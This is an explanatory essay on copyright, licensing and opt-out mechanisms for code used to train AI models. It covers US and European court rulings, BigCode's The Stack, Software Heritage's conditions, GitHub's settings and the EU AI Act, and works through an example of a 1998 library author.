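The day after the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited the decision in a case that music publishers had brought over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the decision. LexBlog points to *Fischer v. Forrest*, in which a New York federal court let a section 1202 claim proceed without an identical copy.

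Because the case never got past the complaint stage, the judges took the programmers' factual allegations as true and asked whether they amounted to a legal claim. Nobody tested the examples or measured how often Copilot recites code, and the ruling did not depend on how often it does.

### Fair use and training

Most US litigation over training concerns fair use. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Two judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models in June 2025, and each ruled for the defendant on training.

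In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to a settlement, which Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* puts at $1.5 billion. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

Judge Vince Chhabria was much less favorable to training in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought it would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if its output copies none of the originals. But he ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had offered too little evidence of such harm. *AI Copyright*, a summary by law professor Contreras (2026), attributes the outcome to "poor lawyering". The plaintiffs have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal,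 according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. At the end of July 2026, Contreras listed no such appeal, but did list a trial scheduled on other issues.

Chhabria (2025) also ruled on a claim that Meta had stripped copyright management information from the books before training, which resembles the theory that the programmers forfeited in *Doe v. GitHub*. He rejected it because a company can't intend to help an infringement if the use is fair and the company believes it is. If other judges agree, the input theory depends on fair use too, and a plaintiff who proves that a developer deleted every notice could still lose.

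But the only federal appeals court to have ruled on AI training so far rejected a fair use defense. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, ROSS commissioned about 25,000 memos with questions and sample answers. The memos' writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*).

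The case bears on code in two ways. First, ROSS's product showed users only the uncopyrighted opinions, never a headnote, so a company can be liable for training even if its system never outputs the copied text. Second, the district court carefully separated copying from resemblance to a shared source. Editors at Thomson Reuters often follow the wording of the opinion, so a memo question could resemble a headnote simply because both resembled the opinion. The judge therefore used the opinion as a baseline, much as memorization experiments use reference models, and looked for questions that were very close to the headnote and very different from the opinion. He found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that 2,243 of the 2,830 candidates were copied.

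It is uncertain how far the decision extends because, as the court stressed, ROSS's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected litigants in other AI cases to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the full court denied ROSS's request to rehear the case, and that ROSS plans to go to the Supreme Court.

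None of these three cases involved source code, and it is hard to predict how a judge would apply them to it. Piracy should matter less, since companies can download public repositories lawfully. Open-source authors rarely sell copies, so a coding assistant may take no sales from them, but it could deprive them of the credit and contributors that the court in *Jacobsen* recognized as economic benefits. A company that sells commercial licenses for its GPL program could show lost sales, while an author who abandoned a utility in 1991 would have difficulty proving any harm.

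More rulings are pending. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, which covers 499 lyrics, both sides have asked for judgment without a trial. Anthropic argues, among other things, that users, not the company, are responsible for any lyrics in Claude's output. Judge Eumi Lee heard the case on 30 October 2026 and called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Press reports up to early December mention no decision. In the combined cases against OpenAI in New York, the last briefs were due on 6 November. The schedule had no hearing date in March, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

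### Munich, London and copies inside models

If a model's weights contain a copy of a program, anyone who publishes the weights also distributes the program and should include the MIT notice or GPL terms that apply to it. If the weights contain no copy, only the model's output can trigger license duties. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions on whether a model's weights contain copies.

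The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA showed that OpenAI's models returned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular training texts, only what they have learned from all of them, and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The court rejected both arguments. It found the lyrics too long and distinctive for the matches to be coincidence, and concluded that the model's parameters must contain them in a form that can be reproduced. The court called this a copy, even though nobody could identify which parameters held a given line. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copying works to analyze them, but not memorizing them.

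The ruling was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said that it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

A week earlier, on 4 November, Judge Joanna Smith of the High Court in London had decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Getty was left arguing that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had imported it into the country. Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy under English law. But she held that this model was not one, because it did not store the photographs and never had. In December 2025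 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

The Munich and London courts disagree less than the outcomes suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model could reproduce specific lyrics nearly word for word, and inferred that it contained them. The London judge started from the premise that the model stored none of the photographs. Neither court held that every model contains all its training data, or that no model contains any. They do disagree about whether a model contains a work if the work can be recovered from its weights, but no English court has yet considered a model with strong evidence of memorization.

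Under the Munich approach, liability for code would depend on which passages a model can reproduce. A company that published a model able to reproduce a GPL function might be distributing that function, but the approach would not create liability for the thousands of training files the model could not reproduce. Someone would have to extract each passage to prove that the model could reproduce it. A hosted service that never releases its weights distributes only output, so rulings on output would affect its users more than rulings on the model itself.

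### Owners who are dead, dissolved or unknown

In these cases it was usually clear who the owner was. Thomson Reuters, for example, had registered its copyright in Westlaw's content. The owners of legacy code are often much harder to identify, but they keep their rights even if nobody can find them.

In the United States, copyright in a program that an individual wrote after 1977 lasts for 70 years after the author's death. If a programmer published a utility in 1990 and died in 2005, the copyright passed to heirs who may never have heard of the program, and it lasts until the end of 2075. Code written by an employee normally belongs to the employer. When a company dissolves, its copyrights may go to a buyer, creditors or shareholders, often without anyone listing individual programs. If Greg Walsh did write the fast inverse square root at Ardent, finding the copyright owner would mean tracing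 Ardent's assets.

Works whose owners can't be found are called orphan works. In 2015 the US Copyright Office proposed limiting the damages for people who use one after a diligent search, but Congress has not enacted the proposal. Anyone who changes the license of an orphaned program therefore risks an owner turning up. Owners rarely do, which probably protects model developers more than any court ruling has.

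Some code is free of these problems because its copyright no longer exists. Before 1 March 1989, US law generally required a notice on published copies, and an owner who left it off could lose the copyright. In 1992, in the first big dispute over who owned Unix, AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued BSDi, which sold a system based on Berkeley's code, and then the University of California. The judge refused an injunction in 1993, partly because AT&T had probably lost its copyright in 32V, a 1979 version of Unix, by distributing it without notices. The University countersued, saying that AT&T had used Berkeley's code without the credit its license required. The parties settled in 1994. Someone who finds an uncredited American program from 1985 therefore can't assume that it is or isn't protected.

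### Wrong names and changed terms

A notice on a file is evidence of who owns it, but it can be wrong. If a stranger uploads someone else's program under the stranger's own name with an MIT license, the license is invalid because the stranger doesn't own the program. A user who relied on it in good faith would still be infringing, though a court might reduce the damages. US law has a narrow exception for copies that the real owner distributed before March 1989 with the wrong name in the notice. Someone who was misled by such a notice and got a license from the person it named has a complete defense. Most mislabeled code in training corpora would not qualify, because strangers relabeled it later.

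The author has no easy remedy against a false notice either. Section 1202 also forbids false copyright management information, but only if the person supplies it knowingly and to help or conceal infringement. The Petkov notice that Copilot attached to the Quake III function was false, but nobody has shown intent to deceive. Tigar dismissed the programmers' claim under this provision in 2023.

Even the license for early Unix is less certain than it looks. Caldera bought a Unix business in 2001 and released the early editions under a permissive license in 2002. After renaming itself the SCO Group, it fought Novell, an earlier owner of Unix, over who held the copyrights. A jury found in 2010 that Novell had kept them when it sold the business in 1995, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. The verdict did not address the 2002 license, which Caldera may have had authority to grant without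 owning the copyrights. But a curator who copied the license into a repository in 2002 would have had good reason to think Caldera owned the code.

License terms also change over time. Berkeley's original BSD license required every advertisement that mentioned a feature of the software to credit the University. Other developers copied the clause and put in their own names, and Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, counted 75 such credits in a 1997 version of the free operating system NetBSD. In July 1999 the University dropped the requirement for its own code, including code it had already released, but it couldn't do so for files by other people, which kept the clause unless each of them agreed to remove it. Two identical functions in a corpus might therefore have different license texts above them, with the older text still containing a requirement that the owner has since dropped.

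Changing the license of a whole project normally requires permission from everyone who owns a part of it, unless the contributors have transferred their rights to one organization. If some owners can't be found, the project can rewrite their code, as long as the new version takes none of the protected expression from the old one. To avoid copying, companies traditionally had one team describe what the program does and a second team, which had never seen the code, write a new version from the description. A language model can write the new version in minutes, but it may have been trained on the old code, in which case it can't take the place of the second team.

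### Proving ownership in court

Anyone who sues over copied code must prove that they own it. In the United States, a registration certificate counts as initial proof of ownership only if the owner registered within five years of publication. If the owner of a program published in 1990 registers it today, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate. The owner must also identify which code is original to them, leaving out any they took from others.

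A programmer who sues needs evidence, and version control records aren't always enough. Christoph Hellwig, a longtime Linux kernel developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015, claiming that it had combined his code with its own product in breach of the GPL. The kernel has one of the best-documented histories of any program, and much of Hellwig's work is in its public Git repository. The court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether VMware had broken the license, because Hellwig had not shown precisely enough which parts of the code he had written, whether those parts were protected, and where they appeared in VMware's product. A higher court rejected his appeal in 2019.

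Reconstructed histories would be harder to use as evidence. A synthetic commit under Thompson's name records a historian's conclusion, so a court would want to see the manual page or letter it was based on. Even proof that Thompson wrote a file would not show that he owned the copyright, because he wrote early Unix as an employee of Bell Labs. If a program survives only as a stranger's upload from 2012, its author may have no document that connects them to the code.

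## Opt-out schemes and disclosure rules

An author who cannot prove ownership in court can still ask developers to leave the code out of their next model, and several organizations run opt-out schemes for such requests. EU law also lets copyright owners reserve their rights and requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Almost all of these arrangements are designed for authors who control the site or account that hosts their code, but an old program's author seldom does.

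### "Am I in The Stack"

BigCode released The Stack on 27 October 2022. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), BigCode introduced a lookup tool named "Am I in The Stack" on 15 November. A developer enters a GitHub username, and the tool, which matches names rather than code, shows which repositories under that name are in the dataset.

Owners can ask BigCode to remove some or all of their repositories by opening a request on GitHub. *Datasets* explains that BigCode then checks the ownership, leaves the repositories out of the next version, and stores the request so that they don't reappear later. *The Stack* describes the clumsier original procedure from 2022, in which a developer had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private repository and make the request there. Developers could only remove everything under their username, not individual repositories.

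The ownership check prevents people from opting out repositories they contributed to but don't own. In July 2026, a contributor to the Linux distribution NixOS asked on the project's forum for someone with enough authority to opt out the whole organization. Members disagreed in the thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, and one of them put the question on the steering committee's agenda.

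The published record of requests is short:

| Dataset | Deadline | People and organizations | Repositories removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1.1 | 31 October 2022 | 9 | 138 |
| The Stack v1.2 | 9 February 2023 | 44 | Not given |
| The Stack v2, for StarCoder2 | 20 November 2023 | 91 | 1,561 |
| The Stack v1.3 | 29 July 2026 | Not given | Not given |

The first deadline fell four days after the dataset's release and two weeks before the lookup tool existed. BigCode's release notes give the deadline as 15 November instead. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the nine people who met the first deadline had 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these because they lacked a permissive license, so the license filter kept out more of their repositories than their requests did. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, 44 people had asked to opt out by the time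 BigCode prepared the data for the first StarCoder model.

Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the coming run on X and updated the lookup tool. Lozhkov and colleagues report that opt-out requests removed 22,066 of some 654 million files, or about 0.003 percent. A malware scan removed more than twice as many. The small number of files removed by request doesn't show that other developers were content, because few of them can have known about the deadline.

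BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months, depending on the number of opt-out requests. But its *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists opt-out deadlines for versions 1.2 and 1.3 that are almost three and a half years apart. Version 1.3 also dropped the repositories of users and organizations that had left GitHub. BigCode warns that because The Stack v2 came from the Software Heritage archive, it may still contain repositories that their owners have deleted.

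### What a removal doesn't reach

An opt-out request applies to a repository, so copies of the same code elsewhere stay in the dataset. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that this makes it hard to remove code that other people have lawfully copied. The rules for The Stack v1 made the problem worse. BigCode included a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive license, and if several did, it listed only the first in alphabetical order. An author could therefore search for their own username and find nothing, even though the dataset included their code under another user's name.

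When a repository opts out of The Stack v3, deduplication could pick another copy of its files for the next release. Hugging Face describes removing repositories that opt out, but does not describe searching other repositories for the same files.

Old versions of the dataset are another gap, because a new opt-out request doesn't change models already trained on them. Anyone who downloads The Stack agrees to switch to the newest version, but that agreement covers only the data. In *Legal issue(s)*, one developer complains that Hugging Face removed their code from version 2.1 but still distributed version 2.0.1, on which BigCode had trained StarCoder2. Nvidia and JetBrains also trained models on earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

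### Software Heritage's conditions

Software Heritage (2023) set three conditions for training models on its archive. Developers must release the model under an open license, with the documentation and tools needed to use it. They must identify the initial training data exactly, for example by publishing the SWHIDs. Authors should, "where possible", be able to exclude their code before training begins.

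Contracts make the conditions legally binding. Software Heritage's *Terms of use for bulk access* forbid users from extracting a significant part of the archive, so a model developer needs a separate agreement. Hugging Face requires an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria for bulk downloads of The Stack v2, and tells anyone who trains a model on that dataset to follow the three conditions.

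A contract binds only the people who accept it, and Software Heritage doesn't own the code it preserves, so a company that copies the same repositories from GitHub isn't bound by the archive's conditions. Hugging Face took this route for The Stack v3. It drew part of its list of repositories from the archive's records, which anyone may use freely, and then downloaded the code from GitHub. In the v3 documentation, Hugging Face tells users to respect the original licenses but doesn't mention the archive's conditions. Even someone who breaks the bulk-access terms loses only their access and may keep using the extracted code under its own licenses, provided they respect the terms on personal data and third-party rights.

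It is unclear whether the developers who did accept the conditions are following them. Di Cosmo told an audience in Paris in May 2026 that they were all using The Stack v2, and asked who was respecting the principles. Letting authors exclude their code is the least developed of the three principles. Software Heritage's *Project presentation and applications to AI*, from November 2025, mentions work with Creative Commons and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, on ways for authors to signal their preferences. Six months later, Di Cosmo still listed automatic opt-out for source code as a proposal.

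Authors can also ask for code to be removed from the archive itself, but only if it infringes their rights. In its *Content policy*, Software Heritage asks for the claimant's address, nationality, and date and place of birth, the exact location of the code, the legal grounds, and proof that the claimant contacted the person who published it or an explanation of why they couldn't. Its *Archive content policy* says the archive guards against requests such as one from an owner who closes the license of an open-source program and then wants the open version deleted. This caution is sensible for an archive, since the old license still covers the old version.

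### GitHub's settings

GitHub's opt-out setting covers people's use of Copilot, not the code in their public repositories. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 GitHub would train models on session data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. GitHub says this data includes prompts, suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and repository structure. Copilot Business and Enterprise users are exempt.

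Anyone else can turn off the setting under "Privacy", and GitHub stops collecting from that point on. Users who had opted out of an earlier data collection setting remained opted out. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But if someone uses Copilot on a private file, the code Copilot processes becomes session data and may be used for training.

In a separate part of the terms, which covers uploaded code, users give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a license to train AI models on their content and agree not to assert their right of attribution against these companies. The license has no opt-out of its own, but it ends when the user removes the content, unless someone has forked it. The terms don't restrict other companies' lawful use of public repositories. However, a company with at least 700 million monthly users that trains commercial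 models on GitHub's public content must let GitHub collect that company's public content in return, an exchange that gives the programmers nothing.

The training license in GitHub's terms covers only "Your Content", which the terms define as excluding underlying content created by others. Someone who uploads a 1998 library they didn't write therefore doesn't license its original code for training.

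Repository owners also have a setting called "Preserve this repository". Turning it off keeps the repository out of archives that GitHub may create in the future, but it isn't an instruction about training.

### Licenses and files that forbid training

Some programmers add a sentence to their license that forbids AI training. The resulting license isn't open source under the usual definition, which rules out restrictions on fields of use. Programmers also can't impose the ban on other people's GPL code, because the GPL doesn't let redistributors add restrictions. An author may be able to impose a valid ban on their own new program, but it matters only where training requires permission, so a US developer whose training is fair use can ignore it.

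Automated license filters can also let through code whose license bans training. If ScanCode fails to recognize a custom license of this kind, The Stack v3 treats the file as unlicensed and keeps it. An author who wants to keep code out of The Stack would probably do better with the ordinary GPL, because ScanCode recognizes it and the filter excludes GPL code.

Website owners often use robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. It works only at the top level of a site, so only GitHub can change the one that covers repositories on GitHub. A similar file inside a repository has no agreed meaning. Software Heritage's *Frequently Asked Questions* express hope that a standard will emerge, and advise that for now only a private repository can keep code out of every model.

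### The European rules

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. But it doesn't cover the specific rights in computer programs, which Article 4 does. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine them. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

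There is no single format for opt-out signals. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten mechanisms, mostly designed for publishers of articles and photographs, and notes that they don't always agree. Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, searched 19.7 million records from 2023 for one of these mechanisms, a header that reserves mining rights, and found it in 115, or about six in a million.

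An opt-out written in ordinary prose may not be valid. In a case about a photograph, a Hamburg appeals court held in December 2025 that a ban written into a website's terms had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the defendant copied the image. A ban in a comment at the top of a C file could fail for the same reason.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations under Article 4. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but not from these two duties. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide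 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet the copyright duty. Signatories promise to make their crawlers obey robots.txt and to respect other suitable signals. On 23 January 2026, the Commission closed a consultation on which signals to recognize, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). Open Future (2026), a think tank that responded to the consultation, assessed existing and proposed mechanisms and mentioned follow-up workshops the Commission had announced.

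The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The provider gives the types of data and their approximate size, names the large public datasets, and describes other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data. It lists the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider also describes how it respected reservations of rights.

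None of this identifies an individual file. If a provider scraped GitHub, the summary may contain the single entry "github.com", although such a crawl can cover millions of repositories. Hugging Face's crawl for The Stack v3 covered 224 million. A summary that names The Stack v2 is much more useful, because a reader can search that dataset's public list. But the provider may have filtered the dataset before training, so finding a file on the list doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. Software Heritage's second condition, a published identifier for every file, would give authors far more information than the Act requires.

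### The author of a 1998 library

Suppose Ruth wrote a C library for reading image files in 1998 and posted it to a university's FTP site, which has since closed. A comment at the top of each file has her name and the BSD license. Forty GitHub repositories now contain the library. None of them is hers, and ten lack the comment.

She starts with "Am I in The Stack", but it requires a GitHub username and she has no account. Because Hugging Face published the full version of The Stack v3, she can search its C files for one of her function names, though this takes some skill with databases. For each distinct file, Hugging Face lists every repository that contains it, along with a number shared by its near-duplicates. She can use that number to find edited copies, including those without her comment.

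Her removal request then fails, because she owns none of the repositories. She could ask all forty owners to opt out, but the library would stay in the dataset if even one didn't answer. Uploading the original to a new account and opting that out would remove only the new copy. BigCode accepts e-mails about incorrect licenses and attribution, according to The Turing Way, so she could report the ten copies that omit her name. There is no published record of how often such reports succeed.

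She has no grounds to object to Software Heritage keeping the thirty copies that retain her notice, since the BSD license allows them. She has a case against the other ten, which omit it. If she succeeds, Software Heritage will remove those ten from its archive, but they will remain in The Stack v3, which came directly from GitHub.

A copyright complaint to GitHub is more effective. If GitHub takes down the ten copies, future crawlers won't find them there, though existing datasets will keep them. The thirty remaining copies all have her name, so a corpus that keeps only one copy is more likely to keep one that credits her. Ruth wanted her code removed from training data, but the best remedy available improves its attribution instead.

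GitHub's training setting doesn't help Ruth, because it covers only her own Copilot sessions and she has none. If one of the forty owners edits the library with Copilot, that owner decides whether the session goes into training. Ruth can release a new version under a license that forbids training, but the thirty lawful copies of the old version keep their BSD terms.

Finally, she puts a machine-readable reservation on her personal website, but a crawler that collects code from GitHub never visits that site. She learns from the published summary of a commercial model only that the company scraped github.com. If the company has signed the code of practice, she can complain to its designated contact, but she will have to show that she wrote the library, and her best evidence is the comment that ten of the copies no longer have.

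### Opt-out, opt-in and credit

Supporters of opt-out can argue that a programmer who chose the MIT license has already allowed almost any use, so a developer who honors later objections is doing more than the license requires. But the complaint in *Legal issue(s)* states that "Copyright is not an 'opt-out' system in the first place." People who don't know about a scheme, or who have died, can't use it, and their silence isn't consent. For licensed code, it is reasonable to answer that they consented when they chose the license, as long as the developer also keeps the notices. That answer fails for the unlicensed files in The Stack v2 and v3, whose authors never gave permission.

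On the NixOS forum, one member also doubted that removal was worthwhile, since companies had surely trained on the code already. The contributor who had requested the removal replied that there was nothing to lose by asking, and that it might keep the code out of future models.

Opt-in would ask the author before training, the only point at which a refusal can be fully effective. It would suit the NixOS contributor, who was happy for people to use the code but objected to training without consent. It would mainly exclude legacy code. A dead programmer or a dissolved company can't say yes, so most old programs would drop out of training corpora, and models would get worse at old languages that few people still write. For a similar reason, another forum member welcomed training on their own contributions, hoping for models that are better at Nix. Defenders of opt-in can reply that a work's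 usefulness doesn't give anyone a right to it. This is persuasive for code that its author never licensed, but much less so for a library that its author gave away in 1998 on condition of credit.

A third approach would let developers train on openly licensed code without asking, but require them to publish their sources and credit authors when a model reproduces their work. This is close to what Ruth's license asked for. Gurioli and colleagues stress that matching tools would need access to the training data. Even with access, the tools could credit one of the forty uploaders instead of Ruth. The real owner is often unclear, which is also why Di Cosmo calls opt-out complex.

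When a credit is published, other people can at least notice the mistake and correct it, but Ruth can't correct a source that nobody discloses. Attribution does nothing for an author who objects to training altogether. The only good answer to that objection is that permissive licenses never gave authors a veto over particular uses. For legacy code, credit is practical because a developer can give it to an author who has never heard of the scheme.
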